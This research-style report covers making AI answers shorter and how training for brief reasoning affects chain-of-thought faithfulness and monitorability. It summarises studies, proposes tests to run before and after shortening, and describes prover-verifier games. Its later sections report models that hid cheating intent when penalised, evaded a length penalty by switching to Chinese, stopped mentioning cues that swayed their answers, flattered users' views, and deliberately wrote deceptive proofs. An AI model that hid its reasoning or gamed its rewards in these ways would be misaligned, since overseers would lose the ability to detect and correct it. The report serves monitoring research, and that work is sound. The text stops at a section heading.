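A model that stays within a length limit has to leave material out, which can make its answer worse. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had a model judge score each brief against requirements written by planning experts, with 1 as a perfect score. Of the 20 models, 18 did better without the limit. GPT-6 Astra wrote 7,084 words instead of 2,333, and its score rose from 0.485 to 0.562. GPT-5.4's score rose from 0.370 to 0.493. Neither model had exceeded the limit when it applied, so their lower scores came from what they left out rather than from text being cut off.

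GPT-6 Astra's score rose by 16%, but the longer brief may or may not be worth having. Its extra 4,750 words would take about 20 minutes to read, and the score does not account for that time.

About six in ten of the failures to meet a requirement were outright omissions, which a reader can't detect from the brief alone. The briefs also contained 27% of the mistakes the experts listed in advance, such as treating an unconfirmed report as fact. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues don't give that rate for briefs written without a length limit, so the result doesn't show that brevity made models leave out qualifications.

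For simple factual writing, asking for a shorter answer can make it more accurate. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o's biographies were more accurate at 100 words than at 500. Borisov and colleagues cite two other similar results. Zhang and colleagues (2025), a different team from LIFEBench's, found that models often used more words than necessary even when told to be concise, and that their wordy answers were often less accurate. When Chiang and Lee (2024) gave models questions whose answers were already in the prompt, the models still wrote out long calculations, often introducing errors.

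The biographies are the best evidence of the three because the researchers set the length. Otherwise, wordy answers may be less accurate only because models write more when they are uncertain, and a shorter answer to the same question could be just as wrong. Together with MA-Bench, these results suggest that a tight limit suits a question that needs a few facts but is riskier for a brief that draws on a dozen documents.

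### Cutting the output off

A hard limit stops the output after a set number of tokens. It caps the cost, but the model gets no instruction to be brief, so the text can end mid-sentence and lose whatever the model would have written last. MA-Bench's graders applied a similar cut at 3,000 words, which removed about 43% of Gemini 3.8 Flash's average brief. The prompt listed known facts, available forces and military objectives last, so those sections were the most likely to be cut, as caveats often would be in an ordinary report.

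A hard limit on output can stop a reasoning model from giving any answer. According to Anthropic's *Effort*, the `max_tokens` setting on recent Claude models covers both the thinking and the reply. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) describes a test that asks Claude for a probability. If Claude reaches the limit before its final response, the test has no readable probability to score. Docker warns of the same problem with older OpenAI models, whose hidden reasoning counts against the limit. Docker's agent software automatically raises the limit for small jobs such as writing a title.

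A hard limit is therefore a poor way to shorten an answer. It works better as protection against runaway costs, when it is set well above the expected combined length of the reasoning trace and the answer.

### Verbosity and effort settings

Each company has a different name for the effort setting. Nette's *Options and Reasoning Effort*, the documentation for a software library that connects to several companies' models, lists OpenAI's setting as `reasoning.effort`, Anthropic's as `output_config.effort` and Google's as `thinkingLevel`. OpenAI states that lowering the effort can reduce the tokens used on reasoning, but does not say that it shortens the final answer.

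Anthropic describes the effort setting as affecting every token in a response, including the text the user reads. But it says that effort "barely changes" the length of replies on Claude Fable 5.2, and that lowering it doesn't reliably shorten them on Claude Opus 5. For both models, Anthropic recommends asking for the desired length in the prompt.

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues found mostly similar results. The table compares five models at low and high effort, all with the 3,000-word limit in their prompt.

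| Model | Reasoning tokens, low to high | Words in the brief, low to high | Score, low to high |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 24 to 3,533 | 2,260 to 2,375 | 0.459 to 0.467 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 170 to 2,442 | 2,344 to 2,399 | 0.451 to 0.469 |
| GPT-5.4 | 67 to 7,467 | 2,065 to 2,246 | 0.391 to 0.415 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | not given at low; 9,742 at high | 4,922 to 5,453 | 0.367 to 0.362 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | not reported | 1,584 to 2,321 | 0.338 to 0.417 |

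At higher effort, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning grew nearly 150-fold while its brief grew by 5%. Claude Sonnet 5 was the exception, with low-effort briefs that were about a third shorter than its high-effort ones and scored lower. The word limit may have kept the other models' briefs from growing more.

Lower effort also leads to briefer thinking and fewer checks, according to Anthropic's tutorial for users of its chat application. In its guidance for developers, Anthropic warns that Claude Haiku 5.5 is more likely to skip a search or a check during long agent tasks when effort is low. Someone who lowers the effort to save reading time may get an answer that is just as long but less thoroughly checked.

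A verbosity setting is meant to control the length of the answer directly. *feat(gpt5): add model_verbosity for GPT-5 via Responses API*, a change to OpenAI's coding tool Codex, added one for the GPT-5 family with low, medium (the default) and high levels. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* doesn't mention this setting and uses prompts to control the writing instead. It describes GPT-6.2 Astra as more concise by default than earlier models and advises developers to revisit old instructions such as "be concise". With a model that is already more concise, such an instruction could remove useful content.

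OpenAI also warns that a model can carry shorthand from its reasoning into the final answer, which makes the text shorter but harder to follow. In its sample prompt for programming, OpenAI tells the model not to treat fewer lines or shorter variable names as simplicity. Someone who measured only words or lines would mistake both the shorthand and the compressed code for improvements.

### Shortening a finished draft

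In a second pass, a model shortens an existing answer. The original draft stays intact, so a reader can compare the two versions. A model must still write the full draft, and the shorter version can misstate it.

Suppose the owner of an online shop asks a coding agent why the checkout page was slow on Tuesday. An invented reply of 300 words might run:

> Checkout is running well again after slowing down on Tuesday. Between 9:10 and 11:40, it took an average of 14 seconds, according to the server log, instead of the usual 2. The most likely cause is a change to the discount feature that went live at 9:05 and made the page look up every discount in the database instead of only the ones that applied to the basket. Undoing the change in a test copy of the shop cut the time from 13 seconds to 2. I can't rule out the payment provider, which also reported delays that morning between 9:30 and 10:15.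 I restored the earlier version of the feature at 11:38, and checkout has averaged 2.1 seconds since then. However, traffic has been light, and I haven't tested the page at weekend levels, which are about four times higher. Restoring the earlier version also removed the new student discount. By my count, 37 students have paid full price since then, and the shop may owe them refunds. I can draft a message to customers if you'd like.

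A shortening pass might reduce this to 31 words:

> A change to the discount feature slowed checkout to 14 seconds on Tuesday morning. I restored the earlier version at 11:38, and checkout now takes 2.1 seconds, about its normal speed.

The short version reads well and answers the question, but it states a likely cause as certain and no longer makes clear that the shop may owe 37 people money. The first error is already in the draft's closing summary, which omits the words "most likely", so a model that relies on the summary to shorten the draft will repeat it.

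A more careful pass can keep the caveats and the best piece of evidence in 104 words:

> Checkout has taken about 2 seconds since I restored the earlier discount feature on Tuesday. I have not tested it at weekend traffic, which is about four times higher. The earlier version has no student discount, so the shop may owe refunds to 37 students. The likely cause of the slowdown was a change to that feature at 9:05. In a test copy of the shop, undoing the change cut checkout from 13 seconds to 2. The payment provider also reported delays that morning, so I cannot rule those out as a cause. I can send the server log, the test results and the list of 37 orders on request.

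| Content of the draft | Kind | 31 words | 104 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkout averaged 14 seconds on Tuesday morning | Claim | Kept | In the server log |
| The discount change was the likely cause | Claim | Kept, but as certain | Kept |
| The page looked up every discount | Claim | Lost | Lost |
| Undoing the change in a test cut 13 seconds to 2 | Evidence | Lost | Kept |
| The payment provider also had delays | Caveat | Lost | Kept |
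| Checkout now takes about 2 seconds | Claim | Kept | Kept |
| Nobody has tested weekend traffic | Caveat | Lost | Kept |
| The shop may owe 37 students refunds | Claim | Lost | Kept |

A simple way to catch losses is to make a list like this before shortening and mark off each item afterwards. Software can do part of the checking. Borisov and colleagues describe ConCISE, a method by Ghafari and colleagues (2025) that writes compressed versions of an answer and uses a model to check that its meaning and named entities survive. The list should also include every expression of doubt, because a check of names alone would miss a change from "most likely caused" to "caused".

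### Conclusion first, support on request

The 104-word version is also a layered answer. The first paragraph contains what the owner has to act on, the second gives the reasons, and the last line points to the records. In its sample prompt for everyday work, OpenAI similarly asks GPT-6.2 to cover the key points up front. Layering changes the reading order but doesn't reduce the amount of reading for someone who needs every layer.

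A layered answer fails when the reader stops before reaching a fact that would have changed their decision, so any caveat that could change it, such as the refunds, belongs in the first layer. The supporting evidence should also exist before anyone asks for it, because a server log records what happened, whereas an explanation the model writes later is one more text to check.

A pointer can also replace information the reader needs. In one MA-Bench scenario, a document named seven partner governments. One of Claude Opus 5's briefs cited the relevant paragraph three times but referred only to "willing regional partners". The citations were correct, but a planner who had to contact those governments would still have to open the document.

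The figure most directly relevant to arrangement comes from a study of content moderation by Wang, Gao and colleagues (*CST*, November 2026). They built software that picks out potentially harmful messages from online discussions, groups related ones under a phrase from the original text, and links each to its place in the thread. Reviewers used this display for some discussions and a reference display for others of matched difficulty, with the same reading budget for both. The researchers varied which display came first.

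When each reviewer's times with and without the grouped display were compared, the median reviewer needed at least 27.3% less time with it. At that rate, a ten-minute review would take no more than about seven and a quarter minutes. Using this display, reviewers made the correct decision at least 94.7% of the time and found the source of a message in at least 97.3% of attempts.

That figure is less well supported than it looks. Wang and colleagues don't give the number of reviewers, report the results only as upper or lower bounds, and barely describe the reference display. They also don't give the accuracy for the reference display, so the study can't show whether the time saved came with more mistakes. They don't say whether both displays contained the same messages, so the time saved could have come from better message selection rather than the grouping.

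In a separate test, Wang and colleagues kept the messages and wording constant and varied only the layout. Two language models rated the grouped layout 0.22 and 0.28 points clearer on a scale from 0 to 2. This is better evidence about layout alone, but it doesn't measure reading time. Wang and colleagues also cite Calabrese and colleagues (2024), who found that structured explanations made social media moderators faster.

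All these moderation studies concern posts by people rather than answers by models. An equivalent for a long AI answer would be to group its claims by source, so that a checker opens each source once. That would lower the time per claim in the formula for checking time without removing any claims.

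## What shortening does to the reasoning a monitor reads

The owner of the slow online shop can act on a shorter answer if it keeps the right facts. But a monitor, often another model, needs the trace to show what led to the decision. That evidence may be a passing remark that adds nothing to the answer, so a model that has learned to write less may well leave it out.

*Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. The researchers asked Qwen3-8B an exam question about a 15-year-old who develops rigid muscles and a high temperature after surgery. The right answer is dantrolene, but they had added a remark that doctors most often choose another drug, cyproheptadine. The model chose cyproheptadine and named the remark as its reason in its trace. After training to reason briefly, it made the same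 mistake, but its much shorter trace contained only a clinical argument for the drug, so only the first trace could have alerted a monitor to the remark's influence.

*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that AI systems are already becoming harder to monitor. The researchers' tests of new models for the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) indicate that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they expected.

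### Measuring faithfulness

Faithfulness is how well a trace reflects what the model's decisions depend on. Nobody can observe that directly, so Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measure whether an explanation helps an observer predict the model's other decisions. Suppose a model diagnoses heart disease in one patient but not in another who differs only in age. A faithful explanation of the diagnosis should mention age, which would help a reader predict the model's decision about the second patient.

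In the test, a predictor (another model) sees the first question, the model's answer to it and the second question. It predicts the model's answer to the second question, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the normalised simulatability gain:

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictor is right about 60 of 100 questions without the explanation and 70 with it, the explanation has removed 10 of its 40 errors, so the NSG is 25%.

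Across 18 models, Mayne and colleagues found scores of 11% to 37%. They mainly tested explanations written for users but reached the same conclusion with reasoning traces. Between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one of these cases, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved.

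A model's inconsistency limits how accurately its answers can be predicted. If it gives its most common answer to a question 60% of the time, even a perfect predictor will be right about that question only 60% of the time. Researchers estimate this limit by sampling ten answers to each question and scoring an imaginary predictor that always picks the most common one.

The measure has weaknesses. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns in its subtitle that a model acting as predictor can bypass the explanation. A trace can also help a predictor without having affected the answer. To test whether the answer depends on the trace, a researcher has to alter the trace and see whether the answer changes. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) call this dependence "necessity" in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*.

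### Measuring monitorability

Monitorability is how well a monitor can detect a given property of the model's behaviour. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Monitorability*, test it by planting a cue, such as a misleading hint, and asking a monitor whether the cue influenced the answer. Lewis-Lim and colleagues use their score, g-mean²:

g-mean² = detection rate × √(correct silence without the cue × correct silence with the cue)

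Suppose a model picks a certain wrong option in 10 of 100 attempts at a question, and in 40 of 100 when the question includes a remark that most colleagues favour that option. The remark then accounts for at least 30 of the 40 wrong picks, or 75%. Nobody can tell which 30, so the measure's target is for the monitor to flag at least 75% of the 40. If it flags 24, or 60%, the detection rate is 0.60 / 0.75 = 0.80.

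False alarms lower the score. Suppose the monitor correctly raises no alarm on 95 of the 100 attempts without the remark, and on 57 of the 60 attempts in which the model saw the remark but chose another option. Both rates are 0.95, so g-mean² is 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76. A monitor that flags everything or nothing scores zero.

The result depends on the monitor as well as the trace. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) had a jury of three OpenAI models grade DeepSeek-14B's analyses of possible security flaws. The jury saw the code, the trace, the final answer and a reference answer, yet its grades were right only 42% of the time, while grading every analysis as correct would have been right 53% of the time. A longer trace would not obviously have helped this jury, since it already had everything it needed.

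### Shorter traces and less predictable models

Lewis-Lim and colleagues trained three open models, Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Olmo3-7B, on 2,223 competition mathematics problems. They applied three kinds of length pressure: ThinkPrune's hard limit, L1's target length in the prompt, and Kimi k1.5's reward for being shorter than other attempts at the same problem. They tested L1 with budgets of 512, 1,000 and 3,000 tokens, giving five settings per model and 15 in all.

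They measured faithfulness with seven sets of questions from Mayne and colleagues. Six require a prediction about a person, such as whether a patient has diabetes, and the seventh requires a choice of which group a driverless car should spare. The table gives the NSG of the traces, averaged over three predictors.

| Model | Before training | Hard limit | Group comparison | L1, 512 | L1, 1,000 | L1, 3,000 |
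|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 29.8% | 29.6% | 33.1% | 30.6% | 26.4% | 25.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 32.7% | 29.0% | 23.0% | 24.6% | 24.3% | 26.4% |
| Olmo3-7B | 38.4% | 38.5% | 29.7% | 21.5% | 21.3% | 20.3% |

Faithfulness fell significantly in 11 of the 15 settings. These settings cover nine trained models, because each L1 model appears three times with different budgets in its prompt. Six of the nine models lost faithfulness in at least one setting.

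Some large cuts in trace length did no harm. Group comparison shortened Qwen3-8B's traces by 65%, and their NSG rose. The hard limit shortened Qwen3-8B's traces by 42% and Olmo3-7B's by 29%, with no measurable loss for either model.

Most of the damage came from models answering less consistently, rather than from missing information in the traces. For example, group comparison lowered the ceiling on Qwen3-4B's NSG from 64.0% to 49.2%. The original model reached 51% of its ceiling. At the same share of the new ceiling, its NSG would have fallen to about 25%, which accounts for roughly four-fifths of the drop to the measured 23.0%. By this calculation, the lower ceiling explains more than half of the loss in eight of the 11 settings. It explains only about a quarter for Qwen3-4B with L1 budgets of 512 and 1,000 tokens, so the traces themselves probably became less informative there.

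Across all 15 settings, the change in NSG correlated more strongly with the change in consistency (0.87) than with the change in trace length (0.46).

Before training, for example, Olmo3-7B predicted diabetes for every patient whose glucose was in the diabetic range and for only 1% of the others, and it cited glucose as the deciding factor in its traces. After training with L1 and a 1,000-token budget, it predicted diabetes in 91% of attempts for patients in the diabetic range, about half for those in the prediabetic range and a quarter for those with normal glucose. Its NSG on the diabetes questions fell from 76.7% to 11.8%. The model still presented prediabetic glucose as the main risk factor in its traces, so a reader would have no warning that it had stopped following its rule.

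On questions about whether a bank's customer would accept an offer, L1 also made Qwen3-4B more consistent and raised its NSG by about 20 points.

The traces did become less informative about cases where the model changed its answer between the two questions. Even before training, predictions about these cases were 2 to 3 points less accurate with the trace than without it. In one example, Olmo3-7B dismissed a patient's low genetic risk and settled on glucose as the main factor, then changed its answer for a patient whose only difference was a medium genetic risk. After training, accuracy on such cases fell by another 3 to 8 points in 10 of the 15 settings.

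A developer who tracked only accuracy could miss all of this. With group comparison, Qwen3-4B's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 89% to 90%, while its NSG fell by almost a third.

### Which influences stay visible

Monitorability held up better. Lewis-Lim and colleagues tested for sycophancy, which here means adjusting an answer to suit the user's views. They used FACE-Eval, a set of questions from *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026). For example, a model might see information that reveals the user's politics and then have to judge whether clean-energy tax credits are sound economic policy. The monitor has to work out from the trace whether the model tailored its answer.

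The trained models' g-mean² was at most 0.08 below the original model's, even though some traces were 70% shorter. Even in the shortest traces, the models first summarised the user's profile and then related the answer to the user's views.

A stable score can still be low. Gema and colleagues found that all 15 models they tested were less likely to record a decision to tailor the answer when the information came from a tool, such as an email search, than when it was in the user's message. The models also recorded it less often when they had to infer the user's preference from raw material such as browsing history. Lewis-Lim and colleagues also found lower scores when models had to infer the preference, both before and after shortening.

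The results on medical questions were less reassuring. The researchers added a misleading claim to 150 exam questions, either about what most colleagues believe or about what doctors most often diagnose. Most trained models' scores fell by 0.1 or less. With L1's 512-token budget, however, all three models' scores fell by more than 0.2, and Qwen3-4B's fell from 0.87 to 0.62. That budget also reduced Qwen3-4B's accuracy on MATH-500 from 89% to 69%, and many developers would therefore reject such a model before testing its traces.

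The cue's influence became harder to see in two ways. Qwen3-8B often stopped mentioning the cue, and the monitor classified 40% of the responses that gave the cued answer as ignoring the cue, up from 6% before training. Qwen3-4B more often mentioned the cue but presented it as agreeing with a conclusion reached on clinical grounds. The share of these cases rose from 11% to 37%.

In those cases the evidence was still in the trace. The monitor's instructions excluded cues that the model used only to check an answer it had already reached. A monitor that flagged every mention of the cue would catch more of these cases but also raise more false alarms. Changing the instructions would not help with Qwen3-8B's omissions.

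Some models also became easier to mislead. The claim about common diagnoses raised Olmo3-7B's chance of picking the cued option by 25 percentage points before training and by 39 points after training with group comparison. A monitor that caught the same share of influenced answers would miss more of them in total. Sycophancy showed no such increase.

### Relative and absolute length

A short trace has less room to mention a cue. In the medical tests, though, the loss to a monitor was more closely related to how far training had cut a model's traces from their original length than to their absolute length. The correlation with the relative cut was 0.68 across all settings. Olmo3-7B with the 512-token budget wrote longer traces than Qwen3-8B did after training with the hard limit, yet Olmo3-7B scored 0.49 and Qwen3-8B scored 0.83.

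On a test of general knowledge, Olmo3-7B's average trace fell from 3,162 tokens to 783, a cut of 75%, while Qwen3-8B's fell from 1,595 to 588, a cut of 63%. Olmo3-7B's traces were still longer, even though they had shrunk by a larger proportion.

A likely explanation is that models differ in how many tokens they take to make the same point. A trace of 800 tokens may contain everything a terse model would normally write but only a fragment of what a wordy one would. The training reward depends on correct answers to mathematics problems, so a model that has to cut three-quarters of its usual text would tend to keep the steps that lead to an answer and drop remarks about where an idea came from. Lewis-Lim and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

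Relative length alone doesn't explain the medical losses, so the way a developer applies the pressure to shorten traces probably matters too. Group comparison cut Qwen3-8B's traces on the general-knowledge test by 76%, slightly more than L1 cut Olmo3-7B's, but only the 512-token L1 budget led to medical losses above 0.2.

### Why other studies disagree

By contrast, Kaufmann, Lindner and colleagues (2026) predict in *Aligned, Orthogonal or In-Conflict* that length penalties make traces harder to monitor. According to Lewis-Lim and colleagues, Kaufmann's team confirmed this in toy tasks, using a penalty on any length above a fixed threshold.

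*Reasoning Under Pressure* (MacDermott, Wei and colleagues, 2025) penalised the number of words and found no consistent effect on monitorability. But the models learned to cheat by reasoning in Chinese. Word counts work badly for Chinese, so the switch would probably lower the penalty without reducing the amount of reasoning, and a person who reads only English couldn't follow the trace.

Guan and colleagues identified reasoning length as an important influence on monitorability and warned that training for brevity could remove important reasoning. But as Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) point out in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Guan and colleagues varied how long a model could reason when answering. Xiong and colleagues instead varied the maximum output length during training. Contrary to the concern about brevity, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average monitorability fell from 0.36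 to 0.29 when they raised the limit from 4,096 to 8,192 tokens. They suggest that the longer limit encouraged rambling, redundant traces. Most of the fall came from coding questions, where the score dropped from 0.47 to 0.30.

These results can all be true, because the studies differ in three ways that could change the outcome:

- **Task.** A model can acknowledge a user's opinion in one sentence, whereas explaining a complex diagnosis may take thousands of tokens. A short trace has room for the first but perhaps not the second.
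- **Penalty.** A hard limit stops shortening traces once they fit within it, whereas group comparison has no such stopping point. A word count can be evaded by changing language.
- **Degree of compression.** A mild limit may remove repetition, and a severe one may remove the evidence.

Kaufmann and colleagues' penalty and ThinkPrune's hard limit both apply only above a threshold, but ThinkPrune did little harm to monitorability, so the form of the penalty can't fully explain the difference. The toy tasks or the amount of compression may account for it. To find out, someone would have to vary the task, penalty and compression one at a time on the same model.

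### How far the results apply

Lewis-Lim and colleagues' models have 4 to 8 billion parameters, probably far fewer than the leading commercial models. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes an experiment on a larger open model, GPT-OSS-120B, in which training for shorter traces did reduce monitorability.

More capable models might also behave differently because they depend less on writing out their reasoning. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that better base models and some architectural changes improve how well models reason without a trace. OpenAI expects models to become harder to monitor through their traces as they grow more intelligent. A model that can do more of its reasoning without writing it down could presumably drop more of its trace under a length penalty before losing accuracy.

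Lewis-Lim and colleagues trained models only on mathematics problems, where developers usually apply these methods. Training on medical or legal questions might teach a model to leave out different things.

Their monitor's task was also unusually easy because its instructions included the exact cue the researchers had planted. It only had to judge whether the model had used that cue. In ordinary use, a monitor has to detect an influence that nobody has pointed out.

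The largest gap in the evidence is agent work, in which a model takes many steps and could pursue a hidden aim. The team considered SHADE-Arena, a set of complex agent tasks with hidden objectives, but in preliminary trials even models with 32 billion parameters couldn't complete the tasks reliably enough to study. A monitor's ability to spot a user's politics in a 500-token trace is weak evidence that it could spot sabotage spread over hundreds of actions.

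### Tests before and after shortening

A developer who plans to shorten a model's traces should run the same tests on a fixed set of prompts before and after the change. The easiest measurements are accuracy, trace length as a share of the original, and consistency across about ten answers to each question. Consistency predicted the loss of faithfulness much better than length did, and measuring it requires neither a predictor nor a monitor.

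NSG would show whether the traces still help predict the model's decisions. The developer should report it separately for pairs of questions on which the model changes its answer, because an overall average can hide losses on those pairs.

Planting cues in the model's input would show whether its shortened reasoning still reveals what influenced its answers. The cues should appear in both user messages and tool outputs, and some should require the model to make an inference. The developer should report how often the cues change the model's answers and how often the monitor notices their influence, since shortening can affect either rate. Some runs should also withhold the cue from the monitor.

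A monitor's score needs a baseline that uses only the final answer. In one of Li and colleagues' experiments, a monitor correctly identified which answers had changed after a hint from an authority, but so did a simple rule that looked only at the final answer. If a reasoning trace adds nothing to the monitor's score before shortening, an unchanged score afterwards isn't evidence that shortening was safe.

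The tests should use the same text the monitor will receive in practice. Li and colleagues warn that a company's summary of a trace can leave out hesitation and self-correction and make the reasoning seem more coherent than it was. A good result on raw traces therefore doesn't show that the monitor will work on summaries.

Shortening can also change behaviour that has little to do with explaining an answer. *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared models with shortened reasoning to their originals on harmful requests, unanswerable questions and questions in 29 languages. The table gives the results for three ways of shortening Qwen3-8B's traces, including TokenSkip, which removes tokens from the trace.

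| Version of Qwen3-8B | Safe responses to harmful requests | Recognised unanswerable questions | Accuracy across languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.8% | 75.8% | 65.9% |
| L1-Exact | 58.8% | 79.0% | 68.2% |
| TokenSkip | 65.3% | 75.0% | 60.3% |
| "Be concise" in the prompt | 63.0% | 73.4% | 69.0% |

L1 made the model better at two of these tasks and less safe on the third. The damage also depended on the starting model. On the much smaller DeepScaleR, L1 barely changed how the model responded to harmful requests but reduced its recognition of unanswerable questions from 51.0% to 34.6%. So a developer can't rely on results from another model, even for the same method.

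Rewarding a model for traces that satisfy the monitor is a risky way to restore lost monitorability. Lewis-Lim and colleagues cite Baker and colleagues (2025), who penalised signs of cheating in traces and found that models kept cheating but hid their intent. *Monitorability Is Trainable* proposes rewarding traces for how much information they contain about the model's own output, without using a monitor. Bakker and Anwar (2026), who worked on that paper, report that this improved monitorability in the compressed GPT-OSS-120B.

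Outsiders can't run most of these tests on a commercial model whose raw traces are hidden. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) recommends that developers run standard monitorability tests, once they exist, and publish the results in model cards where appropriate. For a model trained to reason briefly, the most useful result to publish would be a comparison with the same model before that training.

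## Deciding whether concision should be a training target

Tests before and after shortening tell a developer what a cut has cost. They don't settle whether to train for shorter outputs in the first place. The argument for doing so has four premises:

1. Checkers have limited time.
2. Excess length uses it up.
3. Current training rewards length.
4. A direct target can correct this without removing what checkers need.

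The evidence for them gets weaker further down the list.

### Limited time

The lawyers in JudgmentBench typically spent less than two minutes comparing two long legal documents, so it is hard to argue that checkers have time to spare. A better objection to training for concision is that software will soon do the checking. BAFE can already check a biography for 7 cents, and checkers built on stronger models should make fewer mistakes. People might then read only the software's verdicts.

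Software that verifies claims would cut the time people spend checking them, but people would still have to read the text to make decisions. Such software can't settle whether the online shop should refund its 37 students. Suppose a manager gets 100 reports a day from AI agents and trusts software to verify every claim in them. At 238 words a minute, reading the reports takes more than four hours if each has 600 words, and about an hour if each has 150. As verification takes less time, reading makes up a larger share of the remaining work.

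### Which extra words take the time

Extra words add much to checking time only if they contain something to check. Added evidence can even shorten it, as in the last of the four cost cases, so word count is a poor measure of how easy a text is to check.

A text can also be too compact to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) worry, for example, that a highly capable but poorly aligned system might write an efficient sorting program that people can't follow, because it sacrifices legibility for conciseness or speed. A reward for fewer lines would push a model towards such code.

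### Whether training still rewards length

Training rewarded length in most of the open models that researchers have examined, but this may not be true of every new system. On mathematics problems, some recent reward models score a short wrong answer higher than a padded right one. Some companies' models are also producing shorter outputs. OpenAI says that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, released in November 2026, produce better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which collects the company's announcements.

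A developer can check this premise by scoring padded and concise versions of the same answers with the reward model. If the padded versions don't score higher, a length penalty has nothing to correct and will create a bias towards short answers.

### Whether a target can spare what checkers need

A word target encourages a model to make the cuts that lose the least reward, and these often remove caveats. Suppose a developer subtracts 0.2 points for every 100 tokens. A 15-token warning that nobody has tested the checkout page at weekend traffic levels then lowers the score by 0.03 points. Raters don't have to run the shop at the weekend, so they may value the warning at less than that, in which case training will remove it. Training can also remove evidence such as page numbers, which are of little use to a rater who doesn't plan to look anything up.

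When Lamparth and colleagues trained a small model with a heavy length penalty, it became more confident and less accurate, so a developer can't assume that training for concision will cut only padding.

Beginners and experts also need answers of different lengths. L1 shows that models can learn to follow a requested length, but a beginner doesn't know how many words a safe answer takes. A more workable remedy is to name the reader in the training prompt and have someone with that reader's knowledge, or a model standing in for them, check the answer.

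### Three possible targets

The reply about the slow checkout page shows why the choice of target matters. A reward for fewer words would favour the 31-word version, which presents a likely cause as certain and leaves out the refunds.

A reward for fewer words at equal content would rule out that version. It would also rule out the 104-word version, which omits that the page looked up every discount. The owner doesn't need that detail, so someone has to list the content that matters before using this target in training.

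If the developer skips that step and preserves everything in the original answer, the target saves little time. Cutting the 14-claim answer from 600 words to 300 would save about 76 seconds of reading, but verifying the claims would still take 28 minutes. Requiring equal content is a safe way to remove filler, but it also keeps unnecessary claims.

The third option is to reward answers that a checker can judge correctly in a limited time. If the shop's owner has 30 seconds, enough to read about 119 words, they could finish the 104-word version but would run out of time on the full draft before the sentence about refunds. The 31-word version also fits the limit, but it leaves out the refunds. The 104-word version would therefore score highest on a test that asks what the shop has to do next, without any reward for its length.

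This target is closest to what checkers need, but people can't supply enough judgments to train a model on it directly. Researchers have therefore used a small model as the checker.

### How a prover-verifier game works

Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI adapted a training method that Anil and colleagues proposed in 2021. A large model, the prover, writes solutions to school mathematics problems, and a much smaller model, the verifier, scores how likely each solution is to be correct. The prover should write correct solutions that the verifier scores highly when it is in the "helpful" role, and incorrect solutions that also score highly when it is in the "deceptive" role.

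Before training, the researchers divide the problems into two halves, so that the prover and verifier never train on the same ones. Each round then has these steps:

1. The verifier trains on an equal mix of right and wrong solutions to its half of the problems, learning to score the right ones higher. In the opening round, all of the solutions come from the untrained prover.
2. The prover gets a problem from the other half and an instruction to be helpful or deceptive, with equal probability. It writes several solutions, and the verifier scores them.
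3. A program compares each final answer with the known one. The reward depends on the verifier's score and on whether the solution fits the role.
4. The researchers add the new solutions, including the deceptive ones, to the verifier's training data. Both models then start again from their original state.

The verifier in each new round has to handle the tricks that worked on the previous one, so the deceptive prover has to find subtler tricks. The helpful prover has to write solutions that a stricter verifier will still accept.

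In the version that worked best, the reward depends on V, the verifier's score for a solution minus the average for the group:

reward = V if V is above zero and the solution fits the role

reward = −V if V is above zero and the solution doesn't fit the role

reward = −1 if V is zero or below

| Role | Final answer | V | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | Right | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Helpful | Wrong | 0.8 | −0.8 |
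| Helpful | Right | −0.3 | −1 |
| Deceptive | Wrong | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Deceptive | Right | 0.8 | −0.8 |

The third row shows how this differs from ordinary reasoning training, in which any right answer earns the full reward. A right answer that convinces the verifier less than average earns −1, which is less than a wrong answer with a V of 0.8 earns in the same role. The wrong answer earns more because Kirchner and colleagues chose to put convincingness ahead of correctness.

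They also tried the opposite priority, with a fixed penalty for any solution that didn't fit its role, but training went worse. They suspect the helpful and deceptive solutions quickly took on different styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without learning to check the mathematics.

In a perfect version of the game, the helpful prover is always right and the verifier always accepts its solutions (completeness), while no deceptive prover can get a wrong solution accepted (soundness). Kirchner and colleagues prove that, for provers with no limits on what they can write, these two properties hold exactly when the game has an equilibrium in which the verifier commits to a strategy, the prover responds as well as it can, and neither gains by changing. Real models only approximate this, so the experiments have to show whether the method helps.

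The game also depends on knowing the correct answers. In another variant, the prover earned reward only for convincing the verifier, and the researchers let each round run until fewer than 20% of its solutions were right. A small pilot study found no significant improvement in people's ability to judge the results. A developer who rewards a model for satisfying its checkers, without knowing when they are wrong, risks the same outcome.

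### The human test and the loss of accuracy

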